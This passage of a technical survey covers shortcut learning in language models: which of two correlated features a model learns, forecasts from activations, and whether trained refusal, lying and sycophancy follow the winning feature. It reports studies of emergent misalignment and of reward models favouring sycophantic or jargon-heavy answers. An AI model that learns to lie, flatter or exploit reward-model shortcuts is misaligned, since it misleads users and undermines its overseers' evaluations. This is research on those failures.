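This failure doesn't show up in the feature difference either, because a constant answer produces values in the two held-out cells that average to zero. Viewed separately, the two cells have large values with opposite signs, such as +9 and −9 nats. Accuracy on the training cells also reveals the failure, because a constant answer gets about half of those examples wrong. A real tie would produce small values in both held-out cells and high accuracy on the training cells.

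It is odd for training to fail when two features both predict the label. Many near ties may be between two weak features, neither of which the model picks up easily. The figure may also partly reflect how the experimenters chose the near ties. Any collapsed run has a feature difference near zero, so if they used that difference to identify near ties, they would have included collapsed runs from pairs that are not closely matched. Choosing the pairs by their fitted strengths would reduce this problem but not remove it, because collapsed runs also make the fitted strengths more similar. The experimenters did not specify in the published results which method they used.

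Either way, 40% is high enough that a developer who trains once on a close pair and sees no preference should check for a collapsed run before concluding that the features are evenly matched.

### More than two features at once

Real datasets often contain more than one accidental correlation. When the experiment used six correlated features, the probe and fine-tuning results agreed less closely, and how much less depended on which of the model's layers supplied the probe's activations. The experimenters concluded that the ranking from two-way contests does not carry over in any simple way.

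In the image experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, by contrast, the order of the other features stayed the same when colour was removed. With six text features, several weaker cues might together outweigh a strong one, or the model might use different cues for different classes. Giving each feature a single strength cannot represent either possibility. A developer who suspects several shortcuts in a dataset would do better to test on texts that separate all of them than to rely on the pairwise ranking.

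### The experimenters' own confidence

The researcher who wrote up the Qwen3 contests was about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong. These doubts came from how many experiments an AI system had coded. The team spot-checked that the released code reproduces the main figures, but this does not show that the code measures what it should.

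The two estimates are compatible because many possible errors would affect only a small part of the results. If faulty passages made one feature look 5 nats too strong in all of its contests, least squares would raise that feature by 5 nats relative to the rest and leave the gaps among the other 36 essentially unchanged. A mistake in the code that computes the log-odds would be far worse because every strength depends on it.

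## Why one feature beats another, and how to forecast the winner

A feature's strength summarises how it fares against other features but doesn't explain why. The two main explanations are that the model learns the winning feature sooner, which keeps the other from developing, or that more settings of the network's weights use the winner. Under either explanation, a feature that is easy for the model should win, so measurements taken before training can help forecast the result. These forecasts work well for probes and less well for fine-tuning.

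### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, each training example changes a model's weights in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. Suppose a model trains on Spanish code and English prose, and learns to tell Spanish from English slightly faster than it learns to tell code from prose.

1. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 50%. Every example pulls with a weight of 0.5, which strengthens both features.
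2. Language grows faster, and soon it separates the classes by 5 nats without any help from code.
3. The wrong label now has a probability of about 0.7%, so each example pulls about 75 times less than it did at the start.
4. The model would have learned to use code from these same examples, but they have almost no error left. The code feature stops developing.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed this effect with a small network and two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training longer, changing the optimiser or architecture, and adding standard precautions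 such as weight decay made no difference.

Their formal definition compares trained networks. Write s for a feature's strength in the data, as the untrained network represents it, and z* for the trained network's response to a feature. Feature i starves feature j if

dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening one feature makes a network respond less to a weaker one when the same examples contain some of both. The proof assumes a very wide network and only a small overlap between the two features. The features in the proof are mathematical directions, which need not match anything a person would name.

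Starvation can be useful when the strong feature is the intended one, because it keeps the network from learning weak cues that would only make it overfit.

Models can also learn shortcuts when the conditions of the proof don't hold. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. An ordinarily trained network did worse than chance on the test data, although one available feature predicted every label perfectly in both training and testing. They attribute this to the bias of cross-entropy training toward solutions with large margins.

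Starvation explains how a small lead becomes a decisive win, but not why one feature has the lead.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the model can extract it from the input). When two features both fit every label, each has a predictivity of 100%, so a consistent preference for one has to come from availability.

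To vary the two properties separately, they generated data from two hidden numbers, each agreeing with the label at a chosen rate. They made one number more available by amplifying its contribution to the input, or by passing the other through random network layers that the model had to undo. Some reliance on each feature is reasonable when neither predicts the label perfectly, so they measured bias relative to the statistically optimal classifier.

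Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive. A large enough advantage in availability could outweigh predictivity. For example, when a feature that was right 85% of the time was amplified 64-fold, networks showed a shortcut bias toward it over one that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased. In an image version of the test, a convolutional network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

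Linear networks showed little of this bias, but it appeared in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The researchers explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the output is a mixture of fixed patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions.

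In their setting, a linear network has only one such pattern. Amplifying a feature can make this pattern larger or smaller but can't change its shape, so by their measure neither feature has an advantage. A ReLU network has two patterns, and amplifying a feature changes the proportions in which they mix. The network then relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is availability and μ increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. The exact threshold deserves little trust, because the proof simplifies both the kernel and the data. The difference between the features also first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure of sensitivity, so the result indicates the direction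 of the bias but not how large it is.

### A shortcut against XOR

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse how training proceeds under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights a little after each batch of examples. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), and neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

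Early in training, both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a larger push because it correlates with the label directly. The push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the length of the list, or about 100 for 10,000 entries. Once the shortcut dominates the output, most examples have little error left, so the XOR feature's growth slows exponentially. This is the same mechanism as gradient starvation, but LaBonte and Muthukumar prove it for a network whose features can change during training.

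Their theorem covers very small λ. The network ends up with almost 100% accuracy where the shortcut works and almost 0% where it fails. This happens with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

A larger share of counterexamples, λ, can let the XOR feature overtake the shortcut, because the errors on those examples limit the shortcut's growth. In a simplified model of one neuron, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 nats when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, while the XOR feature keeps growing and eventually overtakes it. With 1% counterexamples, the XOR feature grows less than a quarter as fast. In simulations, the full network can also learn XOR when λ is large enough, but it keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar consider this evidence preliminary.

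A labelling contest has no counterexamples, so the theorem's extreme case is the closer match. But the theorem is about a network that starts from random weights and a rule much harder than the shortcut. A pretrained model already represents both Spanish and code, and there is no reason to expect either to start with such a large advantage over the other.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

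The neural tangent kernel can also describe how fast a network learns. The network reduces error faster along the kernel's eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. With a squared-error loss, by the time a wide network has removed 99% of the error along one eigenfunction, it has removed only 37% along another whose eigenvalue is a tenth as large.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show that shortcuts can correspond to the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), even in a linear network. This is compatible with the finding of Hermann and colleagues because the shortcut's advantage comes from a different source. Lim and colleagues study data in which most examples fit the shortcut, as when 95% of the water birds in a dataset appear in front of water, and these larger groups dominate the kernel. Hermann and colleagues varied how easy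 a feature was to extract, which doesn't depend on how many examples contain it.

The imbalance still affects the network after training, as long as the examples within each group vary enough. It also persists when a penalty keeps the margins small, so the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues then measured a pretrained image network on photographs of birds and celebrities. Labels based on the shortcut matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so while the result supports their explanation, it doesn't show that they could have forecast the shortcut.

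### Counting the solutions

Scimeca and colleagues found that their image networks preferred colour to size, shape and orientation. They attribute this to how many solutions use each feature. Many settings of a network's weights fit ambiguous training data, and if far more of them use colour than orientation, training will more often end at one that uses colour.

They argue that more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones. This draws on earlier theory, in which randomly chosen weights become exponentially less likely to produce a function as its complexity grows. To estimate each cue's complexity, they looked for the smallest network that could learn it with less than 1% error on the training data. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 parameters were not enough to learn orientation. The networks preferred the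 cues in the same order, from colour first to orientation last.

They also trained networks to use one cue, perturbed the weights, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that had used another cue tended to switch to colour. By this measure, colour again ranked first and orientation last, but shape ranked above size.

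This account is hard to separate from one based on learning speed, because a simple cue is usually both quick to learn and common among the solutions. But if only the number of solutions mattered, the choice of optimiser should make little difference. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, found that the optimiser can matter in small networks. Accuracy on a rare pattern was 55.6% with one optimiser and 67.6% with another, and this gap disappeared when they froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs.

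Counting all solutions is also less informative for a pretrained model. Fine-tuning starts from one set of weights, so the solutions near those weights probably matter most, and pretraining has already influenced which solutions those are. Forecasting the winner therefore requires measuring how easy each feature is for the specific model the developer will fine-tune.

### Forecasting from description length

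In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed such a measure. They wanted to explain why models like BERT fail tests such as HANS even though probes can recover the relevant grammar from their activations. They hypothesized that a model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

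The measure of extractability here is minimum description length, the number of bits one person needs to send another the correct label for each text in a dataset when both already have the texts and the pretrained model. The sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next ones, so the sender only needs to send enough bits to correct its predictions. The total is small if the model learns the feature accurately from a few examples, and large if it needs many.

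Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's. A value of 1 means the two features are equally easy to extract, and a value far below 1 means the intended feature is much harder.

In the first test, a small network trained from scratch had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits.

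| Intended feature | Description length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| It has two equal numbers side by side | 242 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The network learned the intended feature perfectly with only 0.1% counterexamples when that feature was the presence of a 1. When the feature was instead that the first and last numbers were equal, the network relied on the shortcut even with a large share of counterexamples.

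In the second test, Lovering and colleagues trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models were the pretrained BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, and an older type of network that used pretrained word vectors. The researchers built 20 datasets from three grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and paired each rule with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words. They started each dataset with 2,000 examples and varied the share of counterexamples from none to half. The more extractable the intended feature was, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it used that feature, and the correlations were statistically significant.

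This helps explain BERT's failure on HANS. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, but word overlap may be even easier to recover, and few training examples contradicted it.

A labelling contest has no counterexamples, so only relative extractability is left to predict the winner. Measuring it takes repeated training on examples that contain one feature without the other, and a developer who has such examples could simply add them to the training data. The measure is more useful for studying many features at once, because an experimenter can measure each feature separately before pairing them. The Qwen3 experimenters did not measure description length, so whether it would predict their feature strengths is untested.

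### Why the larger shift wins in a probe

For a probe there is a simpler forecast, which follows from a short calculation. Let c be the average activation over all four cells of the confounded grid. Let a be the shift that feature A causes, meaning the average activation with A minus the average without it, and let b be the same for feature B. If the two shifts simply add up, the cells have these averages:

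| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | c + (a + b)/2 | c + (a − b)/2 |
| A absent | c − (a − b)/2 | c − (a + b)/2 |

The probe trains on the top-left and bottom-right cells. Their averages differ by a + b, and a simple probe points in that direction. It scores a new text by subtracting c from the text's activation and taking the dot product of the result with a + b. If the score is positive, the probe assigns the label of the texts that have both features.

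Now take a conflict text that has A but not B. Its score is

(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The terms that mix a and b cancel. The score is positive if a is longer than b, in which case the probe follows A. The other held-out cell gives the same number with the opposite sign, so the probe follows A there too.

For an invented example with two activation values, let a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2). Their squared lengths are 10 and 5, so the formula gives a score of 2.5 for the conflict text. Direct calculation gives the same result. The probe points along (4, 3) and the conflict text lies at (1, −0.5) relative to c, so the score is 4 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. A typical training text scores 12.5, so the probe's predictions can be very confident on its training data and much less confident when the features disagree.

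One number per feature works so well for probes because a feature's strength is roughly half its squared shift, up to a constant scale. Reversing the pairing hardly ever changes which feature a probe follows, because the probe then points along a − b and the conflict text lies at (a + b)/2, which gives the same product as the original pairing.

For the Qwen3 probe that averages over the passage, a feature's activation shift predicted its strength well, even for unusual features such as all capitals, leetspeak and the planted random string. Averaging puts brief features at a disadvantage, and squaring the shift makes that disadvantage larger. Suppose a planted word shifts the activation at its own token by 20 units and leaves the other 199 tokens of the passage unchanged, while a writing style shifts every token by 2 units. The word has ten times the effect where it occurs, but its average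 shift is only 0.1, compared with 2 for the style. After squaring, the style is 400 times as strong.

The calculation is exact for a probe that assigns each text to the nearest class average, and approximate for the probe used in the contests. Real features also aren't perfectly additive.

The size of the shift matters for a probe, although probes are linear classifiers and Hermann and colleagues found linear models to be nearly unbiased. In their data neither feature predicted the label perfectly, so the examples determined how much weight each one should get. When both features are perfect, many weightings fit the examples. The probe's training penalises large weights, so it favours the feature with the larger shift, which can separate the classes with smaller weights.

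### Why the forecast is weaker for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change the activations, so their initial size matters less. The planted triggers in particular were much stronger in fine-tuning than their average shifts would suggest, possibly because fine-tuning teaches the model to attend to a brief cue such as "walnut" and carry it forward to the answer. The experimenters suspected this but could not determine the cause.

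Measuring the shift at the decision token gives a better forecast. Across features, this shift had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the shift averaged over the passage.

A feature's strength can also depend on the layer. When the experimenters trained probes at different depths, language was fairly strong in the early layers, much weaker in the middle and strongest near the end. Arguing for a thesis showed the opposite pattern and ranked near the top in the middle layers. A forecast for these two features could therefore depend on which layer the developer measured. The choice would hardly matter for lying, sycophancy and a writer's reference to being an AI, which were among the weakest features at every depth. Harmful advice and refusal varied more from layer to layer.

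### Forecasting misalignment from earlier activations

Activations before fine-tuning also carry some information about emergent misalignment, a less controlled outcome in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some questions draw far more harmful answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards.

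They used two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. For each test question, they recorded the original model's activations and summarised them along 150 random directions. From these summaries, they fitted a linear formula to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, as rated from 0 to 100 by other language models. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Predicting the average score for every question gave a typical error of about 24 to 27 points, and the formula's error was 3 to 8 points smaller.

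This is only a partial forecast, because fitting the formula requires scores from an already fine-tuned model. The formula can then predict results for new questions, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment. Some of its success may come from the topics of the questions, since a question about weapons offers more opportunity for a harmful answer than one about gardening.

A second analysis more closely parallels the feature contests. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts. They then checked whether fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in the same directions. At a middle layer, the overlap at the last token of the prompt explained 73% to 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, while the overlap averaged over the whole prompt explained only 15% to 25%. The last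 token's advantage was much smaller at the final layer.

Here too, the last token predicted the effect of fine-tuning better than the average did. But neither was consistently better at predicting the harmlessness scores themselves. The tests also covered only one model family and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### A forecasting recipe

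A developer who suspects that a shortcut fits the labels can make a rough forecast without training anything:

1. List the features that fit the labels, including accidental ones such as traces of the pipeline that produced the data.
2. For each suspected shortcut, collect or write texts for all four combinations with the intended feature.
3. Run the texts through the base model and record its activations. To forecast a probe, use the layer and tokens that the probe will use. To forecast fine-tuning, use the decision token with the full training prompt.
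4. For each feature, subtract the average activation without it from the average with it, giving both values of the other feature equal weight. Expect the feature with the longer difference to win.

This takes one pass through the model per text, and the developer can reuse a feature's measurement to roughly estimate how that feature would do against others. If the real training data contains counterexamples, the forecast will probably overstate the shortcut's advantage.

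For fine-tuning, the correlation of 0.85 implies that the shifts would put about one pair of features in six in the wrong order, if shifts and strengths are both roughly normally distributed. With the average over the passage, the share would be more than one in four. Most of the mistakes should be between features of similar strength. The experimenters did not report how often the shifts alone would have picked the winner, and even the fitted strengths picked the wrong one in 7.6% of the left-out pairs.

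The recipe also can't predict when reversing the pairing will change which feature wins in fine-tuning, because a shift has the same length in both orientations. When features are correlated in the model's activations, or their shifts are similar in length, the developer should fine-tune on the actual combination with several seeds and test the resulting models on the held-out cells.

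## Whether trained behaviour follows the feature that won the labels

A labelling contest shows which of two letters a model prints after reading a text, but a developer who trains a policy cares about the model's actions, such as refusing a request or running a search. In the Qwen3 experiments, the feature that won the labels also controlled such actions, at least for pairs of features with a clear winner. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depends on how well the model learns the action and whether the cue suits that action.

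### Two behaviours in place of two labels

To test this, the experimenter keeps the two training cells of the confounded grid but replaces the letters with two styles of reply. For example, the model might learn to reply cheerfully to Spanish code and gloomily to English prose. The experimenter then tests it on the held-out cells. If it replies cheerfully to Spanish prose and gloomily to English code, its tone depends on the language, and if it does the reverse, its tone depends on whether the text is code.

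The Qwen3 experimenters trained models on three such contrasts: cheerful or gloomy, truthful or lying, and sycophantic or candid. Here the model itself lies, whereas in the feature ranking it had to detect lying in a passage. The low rank of lying as a feature therefore doesn't mean that the behaviour is hard to trigger. A model could learn to lie whenever a text is in Spanish, even if it is poor at spotting lies in a passage.

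The experimenters scored the results with an inheritance margin:

margin = 2 × (share of held-out replies that follow the feature that won the labels) − 1

Suppose language won the labels, and the model then replies to 50 passages of Spanish prose and 50 of English code. A judge finds 47 cheerful replies to the Spanish prose and 43 gloomy replies to the English code. So 90 of the 100 replies follow language, and the margin is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = +0.80. The margin would be −1 if every reply followed code instead, and 0 if every reply were cheerful.

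On every well-separated pair, the behaviour followed the same feature as the labels. The average margin was +0.80, so about 90% of individual replies followed that feature.

Some agreement with the label results is unsurprising, because the model has to sort the texts before it can show the right behaviour, and the training texts leave the sorting as ambiguous as it was with labels. Still, a reply contains many more tokens than a one-letter label, and its content could have led the model to learn a different feature.

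The experimenters also trained refusal, caution and disclosure, which matter more for safety. Refusal followed the feature that won the labels in about 92% of replies (a margin of +0.83), caution in about 80% (+0.60) and disclosure in about 78% (+0.56). If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests using examples that all happen to be formal in style, the model could therefore learn to refuse formal requests.

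### What the margins leave open

The lower margins for caution and disclosure may be partly due to errors by the judge, which was a language model. If a judge misreads a fraction e of the replies at random, the measured margin is the true margin multiplied by (1 − 2e). A judge that was wrong 22% of the time would reduce the margin for perfect inheritance from +1 to +0.56. Random errors make inheritance look weaker than it is, but they can't reverse its direction unless the judge is wrong more than half the time.

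It would be worse if the judge reacted to the contested feature itself, for example by reading formal replies as more cautious. Language models have such biases when they compare answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), three commercial models preferred the more sycophantic of two answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Recognising a sycophantic reply is easier than choosing the better answer, so this result doesn't show that the margins are wrong, but it is a reason to have people check a sample, especially for sycophancy and caution.

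The Qwen3 experimenters measured inheritance only on the original 21 features and limited their main results to well-separated pairs. For a near tie, a single labelling run would poorly predict which feature a separately trained behaviour follows.

### Learning from preferences

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce one example answer for each prompt. Developers also train on preferences, where each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For each pair, its loss is

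−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a scale setting, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

In the Qwen3 experiments, training behaviours with SFT and with DPO produced the same winner on the well-separated pairs, with margins of +0.81 for SFT and +0.80 for DPO.

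A likely reason is that DPO resembles classification more than its formula suggests. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy that scores each answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a learned weight. A feature can describe the prompt and answer together, such as a cheerful reply to a Spanish text. For this policy, the expression in square brackets reduces to the change in the weights multiplied by the difference between the two answers' features. DPO then becomes logistic regression, the method behind many probes, with these differences as its input.

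At the start of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to how much more often the feature appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Suppose 90% of chosen answers and 60% of rejected ones are correct, while 70% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones use bullet points. Both gaps are 30 percentage points, so the weights for correctness and bullet points initially increase by the same amount.

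Moya and colleagues show that later training usually doesn't remove the weight on bullet points. The final weights generally include the spurious feature if it differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or if it correlates with the features that determine quality. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of those weights more precise but doesn't remove the spurious part. Their exact solution holds only when score differences are small, although they saw the same pattern in neural networks outside that range.

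They also used DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data like its training data. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlations, and to 64% when they reversed them. Adding randomly labelled pairs of almost equally good hotels to the training data raised the last two figures to 83% and 87%.

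### Reward models

A reward model scores each answer for quality. It usually learns from the same kind of preference pairs, treating σ(r₁ − r₂) as the probability that someone prefers answer 1, where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains a policy to write answers that score highly. The policy can exploit any shortcut in the reward model.

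The Qwen3 experiments included reward models trained on preferences in which the better answers also had a particular style. These models followed the same ranking of features as the classifiers, and they also relied on the style feature that won the labels. The shortcut here is in the answer, whereas in the behaviour experiments it was in the prompt. A shortcut in the prompt affects when a policy does something, while one in the answer affects what it produces, perhaps on every prompt.

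In ordinary preference data, a feature rarely correlates perfectly with the labels, but a slight correlation may be enough for a model to learn it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind four reward models. When only one of two answers was heavy with jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon while changing as little else as possible. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across five features, including length and vagueness, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Some of the reward models' preference may come from the base model rather than the training data.

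Developers can also create shortcuts when they generate preference data. One inexpensive method uses a large model's answer as the chosen one and a smaller model's answer as the rejected one, for every prompt. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single stylistic feature predicts the preference in such data. If the large model uses the feature in a share p of its answers and the small model in a share q, the accuracy is

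½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the large model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone would identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. The overall average can also hide a shortcut. If the large model used more bullet points than the small one on maths questions and fewer on coding questions, the two gaps could cancel, but a model that can tell maths from code could still use both.

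Curci and colleagues trained the small model OLMo2-1B-SFT on preferences from several such pairs of models. Its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.1 percentage points, compared with a rise of 4.8 points when it was trained on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. Models trained on a fixed pair also separated chosen from rejected answers more easily, despite their lower benchmark scores. This fits the shortcut explanation, but a test on held-out cells would be more direct evidence.

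Reward models may also learn the styles of particular generators. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports statistically significant correlations between reward scores and the styles of model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose answers are common in preference datasets.

### When SFT and DPO give different results

An earlier comparison appears to contradict the close match between SFT and DPO. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual answers marked as good or bad. They trained 162 models, using three sizes of Llama and nine tasks, with irrelevant patterns added to either 10% or 90% of the training data. They concluded that DPO and KTO were better for maths and SFT was better for answering questions about a document.

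The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, at 10% and then 90% spurious data.

| Task and added pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: correct answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
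| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: answers use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The remaining two instruction tasks had accuracies near zero for most models.

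At 10%, DPO was already more than 20 points ahead of SFT in both maths tasks and about 9 to 16 points behind it in the document tasks. These gaps mostly reflect how well each method taught the task. The shortcut's effect is the change from 10% to 90%, which was under 3 points for all three methods whenever the pattern was a word or a date.

SFT lost far more than DPO in two of the document tasks. In the task with the larger gap, the training answers were all "no answer", so SFT, which imitates the training answers, learned to give that one. SFT also made three passes over the data, while DPO made one, with a learning rate about seven times lower. These differences make it hard to attribute the result to the training objective alone.

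The two sets of results are compatible, because SFT and DPO could favour the same feature and still differ in how much it harms performance on a particular task. Shuieh and colleagues measured task accuracy, which can stay high when a model adds a needless date to a correct answer and can fall for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. They did not test which of two features a model followed when the features disagreed. The Qwen3 experiments tested this but did not measure how much the shortcut harmed performance.

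### Reinforcement learning on extractable features

In reinforcement learning, the training signal depends on which answers the model happens to try, so results from supervised training need not carry over.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' approach to GPT-2, by then an old model. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and earned a high reward for positive text if the intended feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. In one task, the opening began with a rating. The intended feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" after it.

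When training included no counterexamples, the policies earned more reward on the conflicting prompts if the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. This relative ease was again measured by the ratio of description lengths, and a low ratio means that the intended feature is relatively hard to extract.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
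|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column gives the share of counterexamples at which the policy earned a high reward on prompts that had only the shortcut. All the counterexamples were prompts of this kind, so a high reward on them didn't guarantee success on prompts that had only the intended feature. In most tasks with a hard intended feature, the policy still behaved wrongly on those intended-feature-only prompts, which it had not been trained on.

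Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the policy failed to earn a high reward even on prompts with neither feature, so their results show what a policy learns when training succeeds but give little evidence of how often it fails. The results suggest that the ease of extracting a feature matters in reinforcement learning as well as in supervised training, though the evidence comes only from small models with one shortcut at a time.

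### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

Yang and colleagues ran a more recent and realistic test, using tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths questions, which benefit from running Python. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind. They then asked the model new questions with and without the cue and compared how often it used the wrong tool.

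Three cues went with the factual questions: the web-index line described earlier, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The increases in search calls on maths problems, in percentage points, were:

| Cue | DeepMath (the source of the training problems) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| REFERENCE tag | +7.7 | +20.1 |
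| Answer-tag instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 |

The three cues for maths questions were the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and a tag reading "CODE". They predicted the type of question just as well, but on factual questions from the training source, the notebook header and the "CODE" tag changed Python use by less than one point. With the script line, Python use rose by 5.2 points, but it also rose by 4.1 points on the same test for an agent trained without any cue.

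The agent had learned only one of the two tasks. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent associates a cue with a tool only if it learns to use that tool well.

The Python cues might also have failed because of their wording, so the researchers swapped the cues between the tasks. Search cues on the maths questions still did not meaningfully increase needless Python use. Python cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent learned the factual task and the cue predicted it perfectly. A cue therefore seems to cause needless tool use only when the agent can learn the task and the cue is somewhat related in meaning to the tool.

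The evidence for competence is weaker than the evidence for meaning. The agent learned the task that used search but not the one that used Python, so another difference between the two tools could explain the result. A stronger test would be to train the agent to several levels of competence with the same tool and measure the shortcut at each level.

The effect also depended on how often the cue came with a search question in training. When the cue was the answer-tag instruction, needless searches on DeepMath problems rose by 21.7 points if the pairing held 100% of the time, by about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and by zero at 70%. At 50%, where the cue carried no information, the increase was 2.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers ran each condition only once and varied the correlation for only one cue, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is tentative.

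### A reward for choosing the right tool

The original reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalise needless searches. Yang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, classified as unnecessary. GPT-5 Nano received the question, the tool and its input, and the criterion was whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool, not whether the search looked sensible.

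With this penalty, searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, whether or not the problems contained the cue. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the cue rose from 82–86% to about 92%.

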